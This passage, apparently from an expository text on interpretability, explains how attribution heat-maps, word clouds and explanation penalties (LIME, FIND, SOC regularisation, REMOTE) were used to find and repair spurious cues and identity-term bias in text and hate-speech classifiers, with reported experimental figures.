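Suppose "Posting" has an importance of 5, "Host" 4, "Keith" 3 and "Re" 2. The procedure first picks a post explained by "Posting" and "Host", which adds 9. A post explained by "Posting" and "Re" would then add only 2, because the reader has already seen "Posting", so the procedure instead picks a post explained by "Keith" alone, which adds 3. Picking one post at a time like this always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. But the procedure only counts words that LIME has scored, so it won't pick a post to show a cue that LIME leaves white.

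Ribeiro and colleagues tested the procedure on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers compared the two SVMs side by side on six posts, with up to six words per post coloured for each SVM, and chose the one they thought would do better in the real world. Each of the four versions of the task had 100 workers. Workers were good at picking the cleaned-up SVM in all four, and they did better when submodular pick had chosen the posts than when the posts were random. Most said they chose the cleaned-up SVM because its words had more to do with the subject.

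### Three rounds of deletion

In the repair experiment, ten workers each saw ten posts, with ten words in each coloured to explain the original SVM's predictions, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. For each worker, Ribeiro and colleagues deleted the marked words from the training data and trained a new classifier. Five new workers then examined each of these ten classifiers, which produced 50 more, and a third round produced 250. The workers did not know that the web pages existed, so they could not have chosen words to suit that test.

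Average accuracy on the web pages rose, and it rose more when submodular pick chose the posts. Later workers made up for poor choices in the first round. Each worker took 3.6 minutes on average, so three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work per classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues plot the accuracy of the classifiers the crowd cleaned up but do not state it as a number. The 69.0% is the accuracy of the SVM that they cleaned up themselves.

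Several rounds were useful because a classifier that loses one cue can start relying on another. Even without the headers, the SVM relied on the names of people who posted often, such as "Keith". Over three rounds with submodular pick, the workers deleted an average of 200 words. They saw at most 300 (ten words from each of ten posts in each round), so they rejected at least two thirds of what the maps showed them. Of the 200 words, 174 were chosen by at least half of the workers and 68 by all of them. The agreement was strong, which also suggests that many of the faults were obvious.

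It is hard to say how much the heat-maps contributed, because every worker saw LIME's scores and the study compared only two ways of choosing posts. Workers given a plain list of common words might also have deleted "Posting" and "Host", perhaps just as quickly.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether explanations help experts notice a fault, using photographs and a deliberately bad model. They trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 hand-picked photographs, in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

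The participants were 27 graduate students and professors who worked on machine learning or its applications. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The participants said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the areas that had most influenced each prediction. Three independent evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned the snow or the background.

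| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large for such a small group, but nobody looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look. The experiment also didn't include a reliable classifier. A participant who distrusted every model would have got a perfect score, so the results don't measure false alarms.

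The experiment also differs from reading text. Snow fills much of a photograph and anyone can name it, whereas a textual cue may be one word in a long post or spread over many words. Ribeiro and colleagues chose experts because they thought the task required familiarity with spurious correlations. Their crowd workers had no such background and judged words only by their meaning.

### From a learned feature to a word cloud

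A neural network has no single weight for "Posting" that a developer could remove. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues worked instead with learned features, the numbers a network computes from a text just before its final layer. They used convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which classify texts by detecting short phrases. Each filter in a CNN slides along the text, scores every run of a fixed length (two, three or four words), and keeps only the highest score as the value of one feature. These networks had ten filters for each phrase length, giving 30 features.

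The final layer turns the features into a prediction:

p = softmax(W f + b)

Here f is the list of 30 feature values, W contains each feature's weight for each class, and b contains a constant for each class. Softmax converts the class totals into probabilities that add up to 1. If people can tell what each feature responds to, they can judge whether its weights make sense.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) provides this information. It takes the value of one unit in the network and shares it among the units in the previous layer that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. The share that unit j receives from unit k is

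R_j←k = [ z_jk / (ε + Σ z_jk) ] × R_k, with z_jk = x_j w_jk + b_k / n

where R_k is the amount that unit k has to share out, x_j is the value of unit j, and w_jk is the weight of the connection between them. The sum runs over all n units that feed into k, the constant b_k belongs to unit k, and ε is a tiny number that keeps the division stable. If two units contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with 8 to share out, they receive 6 and 2. The method repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the embeddings, then adds up the shares within each word's embedding.

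Like the other attribution methods, LRP can explain a prediction by starting from the model's output. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues instead started from each learned feature and ran LRP on every training text. A CNN filter keeps only the highest-scoring phrase in each text, so the words outside that phrase score zero. They collected the phrases for each feature into a word cloud, using a larger font for phrases that produced higher values. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his". A word cloud shows what a feature responds to across all the training texts, while a heat-map covers only one text.

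Ten Mechanical Turk workers answered each question about the clouds (the paper does not give the total number of participants). In the two debugging experiments, they chose the class that the cloud was relevant to, or answered that it could be either. If the majority did not choose the class that the feature's weights supported, the researchers disabled the feature:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q) f + b)

Q starts as a grid of ones with the same shape as W, and ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. Changing a feature's column in Q to zeros disconnects that feature from the output. The researchers then retrained the final layer on the original data and left the rest of the network unchanged.

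They first checked whether workers could judge word clouds. They trained networks on only 500 restaurant reviews, so that some features would be poor, and had workers rate how well each cloud fitted the sentiment that its feature supported. Disabling the ten best-rated features lowered the macro F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for each class) from 0.732 to 0.676. Disabling the middle ten lowered it to 0.710, and disabling the worst ten raised it to 0.743. The ratings were clearly informative, but the small gain from disabling the worst features is less convincing because scores varied by about 0.04 between training runs. When they repeated the experiment with product categories, disabling the worst ten lowered the score slightly, from 0.829 to 0.821.

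### Where disabling features helped and where it backfired

The debugging experiments covered gender bias and poor performance on texts from a new source. The table below reports bias as the false-positive gap. This is the absolute difference between the classifier's overall false-positive rate and its rate on texts that mention men, plus the same difference for texts that mention women. If an abuse filter wrongly flags 10% of all harmless messages, but 25% of those that mention women and 5% of those that mention men, the gap is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. Every figure in the table is an average over three networks.

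| Training texts | Who chose the features | Features disabled, out of 30 | Macro F1 on similar texts | Target of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies of surgeons and nurses | Workers | 11.33 | 0.950 to 0.934 | False-positive gap: 0.250 to 0.163 |
| Biographies of surgeons and nurses | One annotator | 12 | 0.950 to 0.933 | False-positive gap: 0.250 to 0.118 |
| Abusive and harmless tweets | Workers | 12 | 0.783 to 0.770 | False-positive gap: 0.232 to 0.303 |
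| Abusive and harmless tweets | One annotator | 18 | 0.783 to 0.743 | False-positive gap: 0.232 to 0.205 |
| Newsgroup posts on religion | Workers | 14.33 | 0.853 to 0.828 | Macro F1 on religious web pages: 0.731 to 0.799 |
| Reviews of clothing | Workers | 6 | 0.862 to 0.856 | Macro F1 on music reviews: 0.695 to 0.701 |

The newsgroup result is the clearest success. The researchers had already removed the headers and footers, but the word clouds showed that many features for the atheism class responded to people's names, such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider. Disabling the features that workers rejected lowered accuracy slightly on the newsgroup posts and raised it by much more on the web pages, which Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues took from the earlier LIME study. The two papers report different measures for different models, so we can't tell from their results which repair works better.

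The clothing classifier had no such obvious fault. Workers rejected features like one that responded to "my … year old", a phrase that often appears in parents' positive reviews but isn't a reason for the praise. Disabling six features improved the classifier only slightly on other kinds of review, because most of the remaining features were already relevant.

The question put to workers had a flaw that showed up with gender bias. The instructions firmly told them not to treat gendered words as a sign of either class. But when a cloud contained phrases like "his surgical expertise" or "she supervises nursing students", most workers connected it with the occupation, so the feature was kept. They were right that "surgical" indicates the occupation, but keeping the feature also kept "his".

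For the tweets, the workers' choices made the bias worse. Many features responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are both abusive and about women, and workers left these features on. One likely reason the bias rose is that retraining the final layer gave them more weight after 12 others were disabled, but the researchers did not test this. The bias also rose when the same networks were tested on Wikipedia comments. That test is weaker evidence about the repair because the original networks were very poor at detecting abuse there (an F1 of 0.179 for the abusive class).

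The researchers then had one annotator disable every feature whose prominent phrases included a gendered word, even if the phrases were also abusive. This reduced the false-positive gap for the tweets, but it disabled 18 of the 30 features and lowered the macro F1 by 0.04. An annotator following this rule only checks for gendered words instead of judging whether a phrase fits the label. A program with a word list could do much the same, and the rule works only if somebody already suspects gender bias.

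### Deleting a word or disabling a feature

Deleting words is the more precise of the two repairs. A worker who rejects "Posting" removes only that word, and can predict the effect without knowing anything about the classifier. The deletion applies wherever the word appears, though. "Host" is useless as evidence in a message header, but in a post about communion it can mean the consecrated bread, which is strong evidence that the post is about Christianity. A worker who deletes "host" because of the headers loses that evidence too.

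The worker also judges words from a few explained posts, and a change that suits those posts may not suit the rest. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni warn that changes that improve individual predictions can together make the model worse overall. Word clouds reduce this risk because they draw on all the training texts. Disabling a feature can also remove many related phrases at once, including some that the worker never saw.

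However, a feature may respond to several unrelated patterns, and disabling it removes them all. Suppose a feature responds equally to "surgical skill" and "he trained". Disabling it stops the classifier from using "he" through that feature, but also removes a good sign of a surgeon. Deleting "he" from the training texts would separate the two, but the worker looking at the word cloud can't do this. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest using networks whose features each capture one thing, which would make the choice easier. Researchers working on hate speech have instead penalised a model's attributions to certain words, which leaves the words in the text.

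### Why neither repair carries over directly to a transformer

Most text classifiers built since these studies are based on a transformer such as BERT, a network in which each token's representation draws on the other tokens in the text. Developers usually take a model already trained on a huge amount of general text and train it further on their own labelled examples.

Developers can still delete words from a transformer's training data. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni note that a repair that changes only the training data can be used with any model, however complex. But the effect of deletion is less certain for a transformer. An SVM trained without the word "Posting" has no weight for it and ignores it in new texts. A transformer still has an embedding for "Posting" from its earlier training, along with embeddings for words of similar meaning, so the word may still affect its predictions.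 Developers can also delete the word from incoming texts, but the transformer may recognise a header from the remaining words. None of the 15 studies in the 2021 survey tried word deletion on a transformer, so they do not show how much of a cue's effect would remain.

FIND takes more human work on larger models. The standard version of BERT has 768 features before its final layer, so inspecting them all with ten workers per feature would take 7,680 answers, compared with 300 for one of the CNNs. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest disabling attention heads instead. These are the parts of a transformer that control how much each token draws on the others.

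Drawing an accurate cloud for a transformer is also much harder. A CNN feature depends on a phrase of at most four words, so the cloud can show exactly what produced its value, but a transformer feature can depend on the whole text. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also tested bidirectional LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text in both directions and combines information across it. They made two clouds for each feature, one from the three words with the highest LRP scores in each training text and one from the three with the lowest. In the restaurant-review test, disabling the features that workers had rated best lowered the macro F1 from 0.799 to 0.798, while disabling the middle group lowered it to 0.785. They suspect that the clouds did not describe the features accurately. The networks also had a lot of redundancy, since disabling 20 of the 30 features never lowered the macro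 F1 by more than 0.04 in this test, although it reduced it by up to 0.09 with the product categories. Developers can still rank words by their attribution scores over many texts, even for transformers, but the ranking does not identify a part of the model to disable.

### Faults that the experimenters made

The wolf classifier's makers made it bad on purpose, and several of the text studies in the survey share this weakness. According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, four of the 15 trained their models on a small subset of the labelled data, which encourages a model to learn chance patterns. These four include the restaurant-review test in FIND and the 2010 study of interview transcripts by Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues.

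Three others put wrong labels into the training data. Koh and Liang, for example, flipped the labels of a random 10% of the examples. Such random errors are unlikely to correlate with any one word, so they differ from the faults that a heat-map reader is looking for. All three studies also replaced the human with a simulation that supplied the right answers, so they can show what happens after a correct judgement but not how often a person would make one.

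Ribeiro and colleagues used a similar design in a simulation before their experiments with people. They added ten artificial words to product reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other, but in the final test data it was equally common in both. A simulated reader distrusted every artificial word it saw and then chose between two classifiers. LIME did well, but the simulated reader always recognised the artificial words.

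Natural faults are more realistic, but the ones studied most often are also easy to find. Five of the 15 studies used 20 Newsgroups, where names and header words stand out to anyone who looks. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite evidence that human feedback improves a model only slightly when it is already reasonably good, which fits the clothing result. They add that a rare fault may not show up in a summary of the whole model, such as a word cloud, and that someone reading individual explanations may have to read a great many before finding one that contains it.

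## Identity terms in hate-speech classifiers

Crowd workers could safely delete "Posting" from the newsgroup texts because the word has nothing to do with religion. A hate-speech filter that over-emphasises "Muslim" is harder to repair, because an identity term (a word that names a social group) is weak evidence of hate by itself but strong evidence alongside certain other words. In "My Muslim neighbour fixed my car", the word is irrelevant to the label, and the sentence stays harmless if "new" replaces it. In "Muslims are vermin", the word names the people under attack, and replacing it with "mosquitoes" turns the sentence into a remark about insects.

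In 2020, Kennedy and colleagues tried to train a classifier that would treat these words accordingly, but the problem persists. According to *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026), toxicity classifiers often learn to treat any mention of a protected group as a sign of toxicity, and so flag neutral and even anti-racist comments.

### Training on Gab and Stormfront

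The Gab Hate Corpus is a random sample of 27,655 posts from Gab, a social network with a large far-right following. A post counts as hateful if it degrades people or calls for violence. The training set had 24,353 posts, of which 2,027 (8%) were hateful, and the test set had 1,586, of which 372 were hateful. The other collection came from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and had labels for single sentences. It had 7,896 sentences for training, of which 1,059 were hateful, and 1,998 for testing.

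Researchers go to such sites because hate speech is too rare elsewhere to collect efficiently. But people on these sites often mention Jews or Muslims in order to attack them, so the group's name predicts the label there.

Kennedy and colleagues fine-tuned the standard version of BERT on each collection. BERT adds a special token to the start of the text, and a final layer uses that token's representation to score "hate" and "non-hate". Because hateful examples were scarce, each one counted ten times as much as a non-hateful one during training on Gab, and eight times as much on Stormfront. The resulting classifier gave the label "hate" to a *New York Times* sentence about Africans' fear of ethnic hatred among black people.

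### What the word scores contributed

Kennedy and colleagues took their list of suspect words from a word-weight classifier rather than a heat-map. They trained the classifier on the Gab posts, looked through its most heavily weighted words and picked out 25 identity terms, including "muslim", "jews", "gay", "women", "white" and "mexican". The category is loose, since the list also includes "religion", "race" and "democat" (presumably a misspelt "democrat").

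They then used sampling and occlusion (SOC), which scores a word by removing it in many different contexts, to see whether BERT had the same bias. They averaged each word's score over the Gab test posts and ranked the words. Many of the top 20 were slurs, but "jews" ranked 6th, "islam" 11th, "homosexuality" 12th, "mexican" 18th and "muslim" 20th.

The scores therefore confirmed a suspicion based on a simpler model. The check was useful because BERT can represent combinations of words and might have learned to use identity terms only in context. Still, confirming a suspected fault shows less than finding it from the maps would have. Only five of the 25 listed terms were in BERT's top 20, although the ranking also turned up "mosques" and "muhammad", which were not on the list.

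Kennedy and colleagues do not explain some of the odder entries, such as "Nihon" (a Japanese name for Japan) in 8th place, "niro" in 14th and "nitrous" in 17th. All three begin with the same two letters as the slur in first place, so BERT may split them into pieces that include one from the slur, but this is conjecture. Another possible cause is too few examples of each word. The ranking covered more than 5,600 words from 1,586 posts, so many words probably occurred only once or twice, and a single unusual post could have set their average.

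### Newspaper articles as an outside check

To measure the harm, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the 25 terms in equal proportions. They assumed that the newspaper prints no hate speech except in quotations, so they counted every flagged article as a false positive without checking the articles individually. For the Stormfront classifiers, they used 5,000 articles containing the ten terms that were also prominent in a word-weight classifier for the Stormfront collection.

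BERT trained on Gab got 77.8% of the articles right, which means that it flagged almost 2,800 of them as hate speech.

Accuracy on these articles is not very informative without a detection score, because a classifier that never flagged anything would get 100%. When Kennedy and colleagues removed all 25 terms from the word-weight classifier's input, it wrongly flagged fewer articles, raising its accuracy on them from 75.6% to 89.7%. But it also became worse at finding hate speech, and its F1 on the Gab test posts fell from 59.6 to 53.4 (out of 100).

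### A penalty on the scores of listed words

Explanation regularisation leaves the words in the text and changes what the model learns about them. Training a classifier means adjusting it to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. Kennedy and colleagues added a penalty to the loss:

L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²

Here L′ is the ordinary loss, α sets the strength of the penalty, φ(w) is the SOC score of word w, and the sum covers every listed word in the post. If a post contains "muslim" with a score of 2 and "women" with a score of 0.5, the squares add up to 4.25, so the penalty is 0.425 with α at 0.1 and 4.25 with α at 1. Because the scores are squared, one large score adds more to the penalty than several small ones with the same total. Squaring also penalises negative scores, so the model cannot lower its loss by treating "gay" as a sign that a post is harmless.

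SOC suits this purpose because it largely separates a word's own effect from its effect in combination. Take the earlier two-word model, with "Muslims" (m) and "vermin" (v) in place of "Spielberg" and "Oscar":

z = 2m + v + 3mv

With neutral neighbours, the SOC score of "Muslims" is 2. If the penalty reduces that score to zero, the logit becomes v + 3mv, and "Muslims" matters only alongside "vermin", which is what the developers want. Ordinary occlusion in a post with both words gives "Muslims" a score of 5. A penalty on that score also reduces the useful 3 that comes from the interaction with "vermin". If removing "Muslims" never changed the output, the classifier would be ignoring the word entirely.

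The separation is imperfect because some of the sampled neighbours may be hateful words themselves. To save time, Kennedy and colleagues also used only five samples and a five-word window during training, compared with 20 samples and a 20-word window for the ranking. Even so, a pass through the Gab data took nearly 20 minutes instead of five minutes.

### Fewer false alarms, at a price

The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the results over ten training runs for classifiers trained on Gab. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags.

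| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy on news articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.9 ± 1.7 | 66.8 ± 7.0 | 67.9 ± 3.1 | 77.8 ± 4.8 |
| BERT with the 25 terms removed | 67.6 ± 2.8 | 60.1 ± 6.6 | 63.4 ± 3.1 | 89.8 ± 3.8 |
| Penalty on occlusion scores, α = 0.1 | 60.6 ± 1.8 | 69.7 ± 3.6 | 64.1 ± 3.2 | 89.4 ± 4.3 |
| Penalty on SOC scores, α = 0.1 | 70.2 ± 2.5 | 69.0 ± 3.0 | 69.5 ± 1.3 | 83.2 ± 5.0 |
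| Penalty on SOC scores, α = 1.0 | 64.3 ± 3.1 | 69.4 ± 3.8 | 66.7 ± 2.5 | 90.1 ± 2.6 |

The weak SOC penalty removed about a quarter of the false alarms on news articles without harming detection. Its F1 was 1.6 points above plain BERT's, but results varied enough between runs that the gain could easily be chance. The strong penalty removed more than half of the false alarms but lowered precision on Gab by between five and six points. Which matters more to a developer depends on whether the filter will run on Gab or on text more like news articles.

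Word removal and the strong SOC penalty are the most useful pair to compare because they did equally well on the articles. The penalised classifier's F1 was 3.2 points higher. Single runs overlap, but the difference between the ten-run averages is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real. The advantage is in recall. The penalised classifier caught roughly 258 of the 372 hateful posts, while the word-removal classifier caught roughly 224. The penalised classifier also raised more false alarms on the Gab posts. These results fit the argument that identity terms are evidence in context, as does the F1 from the ordinary occlusion penalty, which was close to that of word removal.

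The Stormfront classifier had less room to improve, because plain BERT already got 92.3% of the articles right. The strong SOC penalty raised this to 95.4% and left F1 almost unchanged, at 55.0 compared with 55.4 for plain BERT. The penalty did not consistently help classifiers find hate speech on the site they weren't trained on. It lowered F1 from 42.8 to 39.2 at full strength for those trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront, but raised it from 53.8 to 56.8 for those trained on Stormfront and tested on Gab.

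Kennedy and colleagues also repeated the word ranking after applying the penalty. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places and "islam" 882, while "mexican" fell only 51. "Muhammad" fell 635 places although it wasn't on the list, so the effect seems to have spread to related words. New entries in the top 20 included words that suit dehumanising language ("traitor", "poisoned", "infection" and "rotting") and words that don't ("alive", "ought" and "stayed"). The ranking is weaker evidence than the news articles because the penalty directly lowers the scores that the ranking uses.

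### The 2021 reproduction

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the experiments, largely with the original code. On Gab, all their F1 scores were lower than in the original study, but the pattern was similar. The weak SOC penalty raised F1 from 60.1 to 64.2 and accuracy on the articles from 70.5% to 74.6%, while word removal gave an F1 of 57.8 and an accuracy of 84.4%. They give no Gab result for the strong penalty, so only the original study has the comparison that best supports the penalty over word removal.

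Their conclusions do not always match their results. They report that they could not confirm that the SOC penalty's main advantage over word removal on Gab was higher recall, yet in their results recall rises from 56.0 to 66.2, far more than precision does. Conversely, they count the Stormfront improvements as reproduced, although their penalised classifier labelled 90.9% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.9% for their plain BERT.

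Purohit and colleagues also tried a new collection of tweets, where the strong SOC penalty raised F1 from 51.6 to 66.4. Ordinary occlusion did slightly better, at 69.1, which is some evidence against the idea that SOC's separation of word and context explains the improvement. They had no time to run the SOC version repeatedly, so these figures are less certain than the original ones. Together, the two studies provide fair evidence that the penalty helps on Gab, but only weak evidence that it helps on Stormfront.

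### Different maps of the same toxicity classifier

A developer without a word list depends on the map to show the fault, so the choice of method matters. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) compared SHAP with integrated gradients (IG) on RoBERTa, a network based on BERT, which they trained on 20,000 reader comments from the Civil Comments collection. The model labelled 94% of 4,000 test comments correctly, though always answering "not toxic" would have achieved 92%. It missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments and wrongly flagged 118 harmless ones.

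In some comments wrongly flagged as toxic, SHAP put most of the weight on a single trigger, such as a swear word or a political term. Dhara and Sheth call this lexical over-attribution. One example was a sarcastic remark about "Lady" Hillary looking down on the "deplorable masses". IG generally spread its scores over more words. In one harmless comment, its highest-scoring tokens included "to" and "http", which would not help a moderator much.

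They interpret the concentrated SHAP maps as a sign that the classifier relies too heavily on single words. That may be right, but SHAP itself could also produce the concentration. They discussed selected examples, but did not count how many of the 118 false alarms showed the pattern or test whether either method was faithful to the classifier.

*Incorporating Human Explanations for Robust Hate Speech Detection* (Chen, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that such classifiers rely heavily on single words. The researchers trained RoBERTa on tweets and scored the words with gradient times input. Deleting the highest-scoring word from each tweet lowered accuracy by 11 points. Some of that drop is legitimate, because the deleted word may have been the slur that made the tweet hateful. Inserting rare or misspelt words that the model associated with the opposite label lowered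 accuracy by 38 points, which is harder to justify.

IG can miss an identity term. In *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection* (2022), Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues gave a BERT classifier the sentence "You are a smart woman", which it wrongly labelled misogynous. Removing "woman" lowered the probability of that label by 0.48, while removing any other word barely changed it. SHAP and SOC gave "woman" by far the highest scores, 0.78 and 0.52. IG gave it −0.20, so on an IG map the word responsible for the error would look like evidence against the misogynous label.

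Hand-picked sentences can't show how often this happens. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, compared 16 variants of attribution methods on much larger samples of comments that mentioned race, gender or religion. They left out comments that referred to groups with slurs, because a slur can be proper evidence of toxicity. For each comment they measured how far the probability of the predicted label moved when they changed the group:

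unfairness = | f(x) − average of f(x with another group's name) |

They then checked whether identity terms had larger attribution scores in the comments where this number was high. For BERT and race, the correlation was 0.62 for occlusion, 0.45 or 0.57 for IG depending on how they combined each token's values into one score, and only 0.21 for Kernel SHAP. Plain gradients gave 0.50 with the L2 norm and 0.06 with the mean. When they prompted the language model Qwen3-4B to classify the comments, no method exceeded 0.32. SHAP's success with "You are a smart woman" therefore doesn't show that it is reliable in general.

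However, a classifier that treated "black" and "white" as equally strong signs of toxicity would get an unfairness of zero while still over-emphasising both words, a problem the newspaper test would detect.

### More robust penalties

A penalty can fail because the score it reduces is unreliable. Many researchers penalise the gradient at each training text. But a network's output can be flat at one text and steep at a slightly different one, so the model can satisfy the penalty and still depend on the word elsewhere. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalise the worst case nearby instead:

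L = L′ + λ max ‖g(x′)‖

Here g(x′) contains the gradients for the unwanted words, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the maximum is over altered versions x′ of the text. The most successful variant of the method for text goes through the unwanted words one at a time and replaces each with the word from a list of spurious words that produces the largest gradient.

They tested this on film reviews with a planted cue. Every positive training review began with "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah", while each test review contained one of the two names at random. BERT with ordinary training scored 50.0%, no better than guessing. Penalising the gradient at the training texts alone raised this to 71.4%, and the worst-case penalty raised it to 86.8%. On the group of reviews where each classifier did worst, the scores were 0.1%, 64.7% and 83.0%, although the last two varied widely between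 runs.

This is a large improvement, but an identity term, unlike a planted "spielberg" in a review, should sometimes affect the label. Forcing the gradient for "Muslims" to stay near zero in all nearby texts would probably also suppress the word's interaction with "vermin", which is the same drawback as deleting the word. Ghitu and colleagues did not test their method on hate speech. They warn that, as with deleting words, suppressing one shortcut may make a model rely more on others.

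A developer still has to choose which words to penalise. In image experiments, Ghitu and colleagues found that marking too large an area as irrelevant did the most damage, because it covered useful parts of the picture, while marking too small an area did little harm. If this holds for text, a developer who is unsure about a word should leave it off the list. Results from Wang and colleagues offer some support, since penalising only a handful of pronouns, such as "he" and "her", reduced gender bias about as well as using a list of 222 words per gender.

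Methods that don't use a list of terms have brought little improvement so far. Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, penalise the quarter of a text's tokens with the largest attribution scores. This rule would penalise a sentiment word like "dull" as readily as a name like "Spielberg". When they trained on reviews and tested on tweets, F1 fell by 0.244, compared with 0.261 when they penalised randomly chosen tokens, a difference about the size of the variation between runs.

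Another approach rewards a classifier for relying on the right words instead of penalising it for relying on the wrong ones. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes training a network's attention to match the words that annotators marked as decisive. In a comment telling someone to go back where they came from and adding "I don't hate all immigrants", the network trained this way attended mostly to "hate" and "all". The network without this training attended more to "you", "go" and "back", which are arguably closer to what makes the comment hostile.

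### A white word after the penalty

Penalising attribution scores during training changes the heat-maps that readers later use to check the model. If a developer trains a model until "Muslim" scores near zero and then draws the map with the same method, the word will appear white whether or not the model still uses it.

Wang and colleagues checked how serious this is by repeating their bias-detection test on BERT models they had trained with such penalties. Attention-based maps became much worse at identifying biased predictions, especially after a penalty on attention. IG also became less reliable after gradient-based penalties. Occlusion and the L2 norm of the gradient worked about as well as before, so a developer can still audit a penalised model by drawing the map with either of these methods.

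The penalties also moved some of the bias instead of removing it. With a penalty on IG scores, the share of toxic comments missed differed by 2.1 percentage points between comments about black people and those about white people, down from 8.9. But the difference in false-positive rates rose from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even in the version selected to keep that difference small. For picking the least biased of several models, no attribution method consistently matched the simpler check of swapping the group names in held-out comments and measuring how much the predictions changed.

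## REMOTE: annotators who describe what is wrong with a map

Kennedy and colleagues penalised the same 25 words wherever they occurred. Someone who reads a heat-map often has a narrower complaint, for example that in a certain kind of sentence the classifier gives too much weight to a country's name and too little to the insult next to it. *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system called REMOTE that lets annotators write down such complaints, looks for other sentences where they apply, and retrains the classifier on those sentences. The paper is the fullest record so far of people reading heat-maps of a transformer.

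### What the annotators saw

The paper's opening example is a sentence that describes Sweden with the words "to be a failure". The classifier wrongly labelled it harmless. On the map, "Sweden" counted too strongly as a sign of hate speech and "failure" too weakly. An annotator might advise making "Sweden" neutral and giving "failure" more weight.

The second half of that advice matters as much as the first. Suppose "Sweden" adds 1.0 to the logit for "hate", "failure" adds 0.2, and the rest of the sentence subtracts 1.5. The logit is −0.3, so the classifier predicts "not hate". Making "Sweden" neutral lowers the logit to −1.3, which is further from the correct label, "hate". The prediction changes only if the contribution of "failure" also rises, say to 2.0. Correcting an over-emphasised word can make a single prediction worse, even when the reader is right that the word is over-emphasised.

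Yao and colleagues wanted to help people who download a trained classifier and use it on a different kind of text, without access to the original training data. In their experiments, they applied two hate-speech classifiers to posts from the Gab Hate Corpus. One was trained on Stormfront and the other on HatEval, a collection of tweets about immigrants and women. They also applied a classifier trained on Amazon music reviews to sentences from film reviews.

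Three computer-science graduate students annotated the maps for $20 an hour. They read and labelled each sentence before pressing a button to see the classifier's prediction and a sampling and occlusion (SOC) map, so the colours could not influence their label. If something looked wrong, they named at least one phrase whose colour should change and chose whether its score should rise or fall. They could also describe the phrase ("a person's name", "a negative word") or its relation to another phrase ("two words before", "modifies").

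### From one complaint to many sentences

The classifier trained on music reviews labelled the sentence "They prove more distressing than attractive" positive, and the map gave "distressing" a low score. The annotator's explanation became this rule:

IF X is "distressing", Y is "than" and Z is "attractive"; X is negative and Z is positive; X comes immediately before Y, and Y immediately before Z

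THEN the label is "negative", and the score of X should rise.

A parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, turned the annotator's English into logical rules. It used a dictionary that mapped 301 common expressions to 83 logical conditions. It parsed about 85% of explanations correctly at first, and the team extended the dictionary until it parsed all of them correctly. It then parsed 92.2% of 116 further explanations correctly without further changes to the dictionary. The program also discarded any rule that did not match the sentence it came from.

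REMOTE then searched the unlabelled film reviews for sentences that fitted the rule. In this example, a strict match needs both "distressing" and "attractive". A soft match also accepts words with similar meanings, which the program finds by comparing their representations in BERT. That is how the rule reached "Self-flagellation is more depressing than entertaining". REMOTE labelled this sentence negative and marked "depressing" as a word whose score should rise. (Strict matching is looser in general than the example suggests. If the exact word is missing, the program looks for one of the same type, such as another identity term.)

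Soft matching also relaxes distances. If an annotator specified a maximum distance of r words and the real distance d is larger, the condition gets a score of

max(1 − ¼ × ((d − r) / (r + 1))², 0)

With a limit of three words and an actual distance of five, the score is 0.94. The program combines two conditions with scores a and b into max(a + b − 1, 0). If "depressing" matched with a score of 0.85 and "entertaining" with 0.80, the combined score would be 0.65, which is above the 0.6 threshold the team set for the film reviews.

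In the last step, REMOTE retrains the classifier with the new labels as ordinary training examples. It adds a penalty like the one Kennedy and colleagues used, except that each score has a target. The target is 0 if the annotator wanted the score to fall and 1 if they wanted it to rise. The penalty grows with the square of the score's distance from its target and applies only in the matched sentences.

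### The interaction score

Annotators could also object to the way two phrases worked together. Yao and colleagues define the interaction between phrases p and q as

interaction(p, q) = φ(p) − φ(p with q masked)

where φ is the attribution score. It measures how much of p's score depends on q being there. In the earlier two-word model of hate speech, z = 2m + v + 3mv, occlusion gives "Muslims" a score of 5 when "vermin" is present and 2 when a mask replaces it. The interaction is 3, which is exactly the coefficient of the last term.

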